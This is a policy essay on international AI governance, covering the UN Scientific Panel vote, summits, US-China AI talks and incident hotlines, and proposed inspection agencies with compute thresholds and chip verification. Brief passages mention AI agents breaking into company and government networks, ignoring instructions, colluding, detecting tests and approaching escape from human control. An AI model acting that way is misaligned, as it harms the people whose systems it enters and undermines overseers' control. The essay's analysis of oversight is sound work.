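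Their stated objections were mostly about procedure, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States raised a more substantive objection, that the draft favoured particular technologies over others.

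Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, had accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology and paying for development. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and setting its rules.

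Both sides have a point. A resolution that passes by 22 votes does little for the Panel and the Dialogue, whose value depends on everyone's trust, and Russia could have waited for a text with broader support. But many of the 79 states that voted in favour have asked for money and technology since 2024 and received very little. The vote let them repeat that request, regardless of who had drafted the resolution. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the two bodies' existing mandates.

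The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for the Panel itself. The European Union opposed the Russian draft but had welcomed the Panel in February. The United States is the only major power that has opposed both the draft and the Panel. The full Assembly, where the same countries vote, is due to take up the draft in December 2026 and will probably pass it by a similar margin.

### The exclusion of military AI

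Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI as they revised resolution 79/325. In an early draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. A version of 24 June 2025 made clear that the resolution itself did not cover military uses, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. By 17 July, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) had extended the exclusion to everything the Panel and the Dialogue would do.

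Without this exclusion, states would probably not have reached consensus. Russia had already voted against a UN resolution on military AI, and the United States soon would. Either could have demanded a vote on a panel with a mandate to study targeting software. The exclusion also explains how Russia can present itself as a champion of the UN's role in AI while saying that military AI needs no further restrictions. Chumakov's draft also leaves out military uses.

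The Panel's mandate prevents it from examining most of the ways in which AI might start or widen a war. It can't assess whether automated systems could escalate a clash, whether AI could expose hidden nuclear missiles, or how far officers trust a computer's list of targets. The Panel reads its mandate as excluding even military misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, so it can study whether AI would help a terrorist make a virus but not whether it would help an army do so. The American delegate's advice to concentrate on peace and security was especially awkward because the mandate excludes much of that subject.

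Some of the Panel's work will be useful to armies anyway, because an AI agent that ignores its instructions in a company's network might also do so in a military one. The Panel's findings on models that can detect when they are being tested, or on agents that collude, should therefore matter as much to defence ministries as to regulators.

With a military mandate, the Panel could have assessed published research without seeing classified documents. It could have judged, for example, how much weight to give experiments on cadets' trust in AI and on language models in simulated nuclear crises. Governments that discuss military AI in Geneva have no comparable panel to do this. It is unclear how much more the mandate would have achieved, because the Panel already struggles to get information from companies, and armies would share far less.

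## What have summits and US-China talks added?

Since 2023, governments that found the UN too slow or too crowded have tried working outside it, through a series of AI summits that the leading companies also attend and through direct talks between the United States and China. Neither has produced a binding rule, but both have involved people whom the UN struggles to reach.

### From safety to investment

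Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The two countries have not both signed a text about catastrophic risk at any later summit.

| Summit | Text | Who endorsed it | Who refused | A commitment that outsiders can check |
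|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who attended | Publish a scientific report on AI risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China | 16 companies to publish safety plans by the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Britain, United States | $400 million for Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI |
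| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and organisations, including Britain, China and the United States | None of the leading AI powers | Developers to share anonymised data on how people use their models |

The scientific report appeared as promised, but the companies' record since Seoul is mixed. Four more developers later joined the original 16, and by late 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with a published plan. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below a set limit. That promise matters more than publishing a plan and is much harder to check, because each company chooses the limit and judges for itself whether its models have reached it.

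By the Paris summit, the hosts had dropped "safety" from the title. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead, and France announced €109 billion of planned private investment there. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security, whereas Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

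India's declaration a year later dealt mainly with economic growth, skills and access to computing power. Its commitments are voluntary, which helps explain how the United States could sign it at the summit where Kratsios rejected global AI governance.

There were good reasons to change the subject. Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so a summit about restraining developers gives them little to do. Cheaper computing power or models that work in their own languages would help them soon. Vance also argued that strict rules tend to protect the companies already ahead. Some researchers thought catastrophic risks were too speculative to take up so much of the leaders' time.

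Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted future summits to treat the security risks of AI more urgently. This seems the stronger argument, because companies will invest in data centres without a summit but have few other occasions to discuss the dangers of their products with many heads of government at once. It seems stronger still since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies and government websites. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, the first since those break-ins, in Geneva in 2027.

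### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the scientific report. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. More than 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide on the content. The UK AI Security Institute provides the staff. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, according to TIME.

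The 2026 edition says that criminals and state-linked hackers already use general-purpose AI in their attacks. It describes an AI agent that finished in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cyber-security competition. It judged that AI could not yet carry out a whole cyber attack by itself, but the attack on Hugging Face five months later makes that judgment look out of date. The edition also reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. It finds that current systems are not capable enough to escape human control, but are getting better at the relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help.

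The International AI Safety Report overlaps with the UN Panel's report, but their mandates differ. The Safety Report concentrates on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, while the Panel also covers AI's benefits and its effects on development. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the Panel's mandate. The Safety Report has no such exclusion, but its focus on general-purpose models leaves out most of the specialised software in weapons. The Assembly appoints the Panel's members, taking regional balance into account. A government that distrusts Britain or the summits can dismiss the Safety Report more easily than a report from a panel that 117 countries voted for.

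### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats and security officials led the delegations. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed while Biden was president, although he and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons that November.

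A different part of government handles the talks that resumed in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

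The US and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in wording. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

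The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but researchers reserve the term for systems that nobody has built. Under the researchers' definition, a channel for superintelligence incidents would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a power company. The announcements do not define an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

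Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI. He gives two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026): that humans are always involved in "any military decisions" that AI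 makes, and that no "major military operation" begins without a human. Under the second version, an army could launch a thousand drones on one officer's order and leave every later decision to the software.

China's published account was more general. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The military understanding is so far only one minister's description of a conversation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

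UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed that the exchange due by November would take place on the 27th. On the 24th, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, there was no confirmation that the officials had met. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

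### What a hotline can prevent

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The next year the two governments installed a direct link between Washington and Moscow. They used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than phone calls through interpreters.

The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate. The Soviets might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. In December 1979, President Carter used the link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which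 Carter did not believe, and the invasion continued.

A hotline can therefore prevent a war that neither side wants, if one side can give the other a fact it needs. But it can't stop a government from doing what it has already decided to do, and either side can use it to lie.

An AI incident would be harder to explain than the movements of Johnson's aircraft. Johnson knew where the aircraft were because they belonged to his navy, but an American president might know nothing about an agent that a private company was testing. California's 2025 AI safety law gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and the reports go to a state office. Soviet ships could also watch what the aircraft did, whereas Chinese officials would need to see an agent's instructions and records to believe that it had escaped by accident. Sharing these might reveal what the model could do and how to attack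 it.

The closest Cold War precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. Officials therefore knew when they had to use the hotline. A similar agreement on AI could list a few events that require a warning, such as an AI agent entering the other country's power grid or military networks, and the records the sender must provide. It would also require each government to make its companies report such events quickly.

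Channels between China and the United States tend to close when relations are worst. Their militaries began meeting under a maritime safety agreement in 1998, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

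Military contacts have since improved. Officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, but progress on a memorandum to prevent accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trade officials run the AI dialogue, which gives it senior attention and regular meetings but also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end it. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027.

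### Small groups and universal forums

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could change how most frontier developers behave, which the other 191 UN members could not do by agreeing among themselves. Two governments can also share secrets that neither would reveal to a meeting of 193. The summits show that a small group can also be quicker. The Bletchley governments had an interim scientific report within seven months, while UN members took almost two years to create their Panel.

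However, small groups leave out people who may be harmed. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia that an American company's agent had entered its Medicare portal. The UN doesn't provide such warnings either, but smaller states can propose that it do so and put the proposal to a vote. Great powers may also settle matters to suit themselves. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin recently issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risks and UN reform, according to The Korea Times. China supports a larger UN role in AI and has proposed a new AI organisation but, like the United States, has kept its incident channel bilateral.

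The advantage of small groups is also easy to exaggerate. They have been better at producing reports and voluntary promises, which is useful, but they have not restrained the countries with the most powerful AI. The summit declarations gained signatures as their commitments became weaker.

The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons suggests the two approaches can work in sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on most of the text privately and submitted identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then insisted on changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty by 95 votes to 4. India considered the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and tested a nuclear device in 1974, but most countries eventually accepted inspections under it.

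Washington and Beijing could do something similar with AI by first agreeing on which incidents to report and then inviting other countries to join. Those countries would probably ask for better access to AI in return. The main obstacle is American policy. In September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, on the same day he endorsed minimum guardrails.

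## Would a new international AI agency work?

Whether a new international AI agency would work depends mostly on what governments ask it to do. An agency that summarises research needs good scientists and a modest budget, but one that inspects data centres also needs permission from the countries that host them. Two governments can both support "an AI agency" and want different things. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts earlier proposals into seven kinds: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing rules, responding to emergencies, joint research, and distributing benefits.

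### Six jobs and their models

| Job | Usual model | What an AI body would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | The UN's climate panel | Report what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits | The UN's Scientific Panel does this for civilian AI |
| Set and certify standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Check whether each country regulates its developers properly | Proposals only |
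| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Count chips and check what developers do with them | Proposals only |
| Do research together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Study how to make advanced AI safe | Proposals only |
| Report incidents | The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | Warn other countries about runaway agents and similar failures | A US-China channel announced, but no worldwide system |
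| Share benefits | Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines | Provide models, computing power and training | A Chinese-led organisation, and a proposed UN fund |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examined most of these jobs and found obstacles to each. A panel needs research to summarise, and scientists had published relatively little on the risks of advanced AI. The climate panel's assessment, by comparison, had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. A joint laboratory might struggle to get access to companies' models, and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most powerful ones. A body that distributed AI would also have to avoid spreading dangerous abilities.

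ICAO sets safety standards for aviation and audits how well governments enforce them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack propose a similar organisation for AI, which would certify countries instead of individual companies. Its members would ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries AI chips. A few major states could start the scheme, and others would have a commercial reason to join.

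Aviation shows that such pressure can work. In 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Thailand then re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. But Thailand needed access to foreign airports more than other countries needed Thai airlines. A group of countries that banned American AI would lose many of the best models, so the United States could probably wait for them to give in.

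Incident reporting looks easier. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to warn others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The Soviet Union signed it because the duty to warn was a small burden and it also wanted warnings from its neighbours. A similar AI convention could have given Australia a right to prompt notice of the Medicare breach, if it had also required governments to collect reports from their companies.

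### What campaigners and governments have asked for

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI, and to enforce the ban. Examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval. With a few weeks left, governments have not reached an agreement. Red lines let countries rule out an outcome without settling every other question about AI, but an inspector would still need something to measure, such as how often a model copies itself in a particular test.

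Other campaigners want to stop the most advanced research. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid very large training runs, move most AI chips into monitored sites and restrict research that makes training more efficient.

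Governments have asked for much less. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with 22 leaders' names on it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates among them, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The 22 leaders want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models crossed capability thresholds, which the leaders did not define.

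Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that the signatories do not want to slow AI research. Their agency would therefore have to make models safer without delaying them much. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

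That month Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to begin talks on an "AI Risk Management Framework" with common testing methods, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to take part, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted it within a year and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. The summit left out military AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to push for the talks.

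Mottley's own, more concrete request was that small countries be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. A government could put that in a contract without waiting for an agency, though a small country like Barbados has less bargaining power than Germany.

### China's organisation

The only new intergovernmental organisation so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The number of founders has since risen to 38. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first founder to approve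 the agreement.

Anna Sytnik describes the terms of the WAICO agreement in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It has a secretariat but no permanent body of independent experts, and members must settle disputes by consultation. The agreement doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor may provide, so China could have great influence despite its single vote. It hosts the headquarters and is by far the richest founder with advanced models of its own.

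WAICO mainly shares benefits. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and will give 30 countries a system that warns of dangerous weather. These offers appeal to governments that have waited since 2024 for a UN fund. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. That seems right, because a ministry whose staff trained on Chinese systems will probably buy more of them.

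No G7 or EU member has joined WAICO, nor has India. Sytnik reports that the US government drafted a warning that countries that joined might lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Kazakhstan and South Africa, both WAICO founders, also signed the call for control of frontier models, so a country can support China's organisation and independent testing. But WAICO has no inspectors, and nothing in the terms Sytnik describes would let it examine a Chinese laboratory.

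### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In 1946, governments first tried to put a dangerous new technology under an international agency. That June, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the world's most dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The authority would have its own inspectors, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working.

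The Soviet Union instead wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto or open its territory to an authority it expected Americans to dominate. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. Stalin was already building a bomb, which his scientists tested in 1949.

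An AI treaty would face the same quarrel over who stops first. If the United States proposed a freeze while its companies were ahead, China would see it as an attempt to make that lead permanent. Waiting until China had caught up would mean the United States giving up its advantage in exchange for a promise.

President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. It left existing arsenals alone. Countries could get help with nuclear power and medicine if they let inspectors check that they were not using it to make weapons. Broad inspections came only after the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, more than two decades after Baruch's speech. The IAEA's founders needed both help and inspections in the bargain. WAICO offers developing countries help without inspections, while the call for control covers testing in much more detail than what poorer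 countries would get in return.

### How nuclear safeguards work

A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the 1968 treaty must declare all its nuclear material and give the IAEA the designs of the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts of its material. If a store begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80, it should contain 520. Inspectors measure the material, check seals and cameras, and take samples. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the Security Council.

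Chips are easier to count than plutonium, some of which sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. In 2003 Japan reported that a gap of 206 kilograms had built up over 25 years in the plutonium accounts of its Tokai plant. It blamed most of the gap on measurement and calculation errors. An AI chip stays in one piece and can carry a serial number, and very few companies make the best ones. If a data centre has 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 500, inspectors should find exactly 11,500.

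The comparison is much weaker for the models themselves. Plutonium is the dangerous material in a bomb, whereas chips are only the machines that produce and run a dangerous model. The model consists of weights, numbers learned in training, and a trillion of them can fit on a portable drive. A theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 8 kilograms short, but a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy told the news site Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Counting chips would still help after a theft, because running many copies of a large model takes many chips.

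Inspectors would also find it harder to check the use of a data centre than that of a uranium enrichment plant. A few particles of highly enriched uranium can show that a plant has gone beyond making reactor fuel. But the same chips can train a new AI model one day and run an existing one for customers the next, so inspectors would need records from inside the computers.

Inspectors who see only what a country declares can miss the most important sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex the IAEA had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agency would need similar access from the start.

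Referral to the Security Council has a mixed record even for nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the country tested a bomb in 2006. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions within a year. The United States and China have the most AI to inspect, and each can veto any Council penalty against itself.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards, although they let the IAEA visit some civilian sites. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect countries such as Norway and Kenya but not most of the world's frontier developers. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. For 13 years each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk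 in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out.

### How a compute threshold loses reach

Many proposals would apply strict rules only to models whose training takes more than a certain amount of compute. California's 2025 AI safety law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Such a threshold spares universities and small companies, and inspectors can estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran.

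But developers keep getting the same capability from less computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or slightly more than threefold a year. Suppose it falls exactly threefold a year, and one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100.

| Years after the rule begins | Calculations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day training run |
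|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

After three years, a developer needs only 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or one twenty-seventh, of the original compute. A model as capable as the ones that prompted the rule then falls far below its threshold. Newer chips would reduce the number further.

The agency could divide its threshold by three every year, but it would then have to watch many more and much smaller sites. If the trend lasted about seven and a half years, the same training run would fit on a single eight-chip server. This is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft restricts research into efficient training as well as large training runs. Governments would find the research restrictions far harder to accept, because an ordinary computer scientist could break the law by publishing a more efficient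 method.

A compute threshold can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few years, which might be long enough to repair the software it threatens or to screen DNA orders. For a permanent rule, the agency would have to test what models can do, as the call for control suggests, and so would need access to the models as well as the buildings.

### What inspectors could check

| Method | What inspectors would examine | What they could detect | How ready it is |
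|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supplier records | Serial numbers, sales, deliveries of specialised equipment | Missing chips, undeclared data centres | Usable now if suppliers cooperate |
| Site visits and building designs | Chips, halls and floor plans | Undeclared equipment, rooms missing from the plans | Usable now with access |
| Cameras and seals | Movements of chips and monitoring equipment | Removal or tampering | Cameras are already standard in data centres |
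| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Accounts from engineers and managers | Secret projects, false declarations | Usable now, but staff need protection |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Training records and saved copies of the model | A false account of how a developer trained it | Researchers have methods, unproven at frontier scale |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Data moving between chips | Large training runs that nobody declared | Needs development and independent testing |
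| Security features inside chips | Signed records of a chip's location and use | Chips in the wrong place or doing forbidden work | Early location checks exist; records of use need more work |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining several independent methods, so that one failure doesn't undermine the whole system. Some of the checks are simple. For instance, it would be suspicious if a big AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Inspectors could also compare a finished data centre with its design, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. Physical searches would be less useful if training were spread over many small sites, but whistleblowers could still report it and chip registers could still show who owned the hardware.

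Inspectors might check a training run that they did not watch by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on their own machines and see whether they got nearly the same result. If 5 per cent of the intervals were false and inspectors checked 50, they would have a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one false interval. They would not need to repeat the entire run, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

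The developer would have to let inspectors use its data and methods, however, and an inspector from a rival country might take these back to their own country. Ho and colleagues suggest automated monitoring, perhaps with AI, that would report only whether a training run complied with the rules. Both sides would have to trust the monitoring software, so each would want to examine it and perhaps build its own version.

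*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. That substitute is more useful between countries that trust each other. The United States and China would find it easier to accept a sealed device on a chip than foreign engineers in their laboratories, but sealed devices don't yet work well enough. With today's methods, an agency could keep a decent register of large data centres, but could not give either government strong assurance that the other had stopped developing superintelligence.

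### Objections and replies

Governments dislike giving foreigners authority over an industry that matters to their armies and economies. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an international AI organisation but accepted that countries would not give it strong powers until they agreed on its purpose and membership. The organisation would begin as a forum for discussing policy and take on more later. Certifying national regulators would intrude less than international inspections, since foreign auditors would mostly examine a government's work and seldom enter a company's laboratory. This would make a certification scheme easier for countries to join, but it would also make it easier for a government to shield a favoured company.

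Companies or powerful countries could also capture an agency. It would need engineers who understand frontier models, and most of them work, or hope to work, for the companies it would supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a single body that would set standards, carry out inspections and share benefits, as the IAEA does. Sharing benefits would help persuade poorer countries to join, but it would also give the agency a reason to be lenient with the companies whose products it distributed. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the same officials were promoting and regulating nuclear power. Separate organisations for benefits and inspections would be safer, even if diplomats had to link them in one deal.

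In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) responds to worries about foreign control by pointing out that countries already depend on decisions made elsewhere. He writes that in the summer of 2026 an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and that two weeks later the government let about a hundred American institutions use it. British and American institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. An international testing team could start on the same voluntary basis. Developers could refuse, but they already accept such tests, partly because good results help them sell their products.

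The IAEA's history suggests that a full inspection system would take far too long to set up. The agency was working less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it in a speech, but several generations of AI models would appear in that time. Ho and colleagues recommend letting small expert groups update technical standards and the countries with frontier developers deal with urgent risks first. Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention only five months after Chernobyl. Relying on a disaster for speed is uncomfortable, but governments could at least have a draft ready.

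Strict rules might also delay medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper services. An agency that tested only the few most capable models would leave nearly all uses of AI alone, though, and a few weeks of testing would do little harm compared with a serious accident. This defence doesn't cover a long halt to frontier research, which could lead to deaths if the halted models would have cured diseases. Supporters of a halt have to show that the danger is great enough to justify that loss, and scientists still disagree about how great it is.

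American refusal is the biggest obstacle at present. Trump wants the US government to monitor AI itself, through the Department of Justice, according to Arab News. Without the United States, an agency could not inspect most of the companies that worry its founders, but it could still share incident reports, train regulators and help countries test the models they buy. That would be useful where expertise is scarcest. Gill noted that rich countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

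The refusal might not last. The Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War, until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them for the 1987 missile treaty. The Americans had demanded inspections for decades, but then worried about how much Soviet inspectors would see. An American president who wanted to be sure that China was keeping a promise about AI would need some way to check, and China would insist on checking American companies in return.
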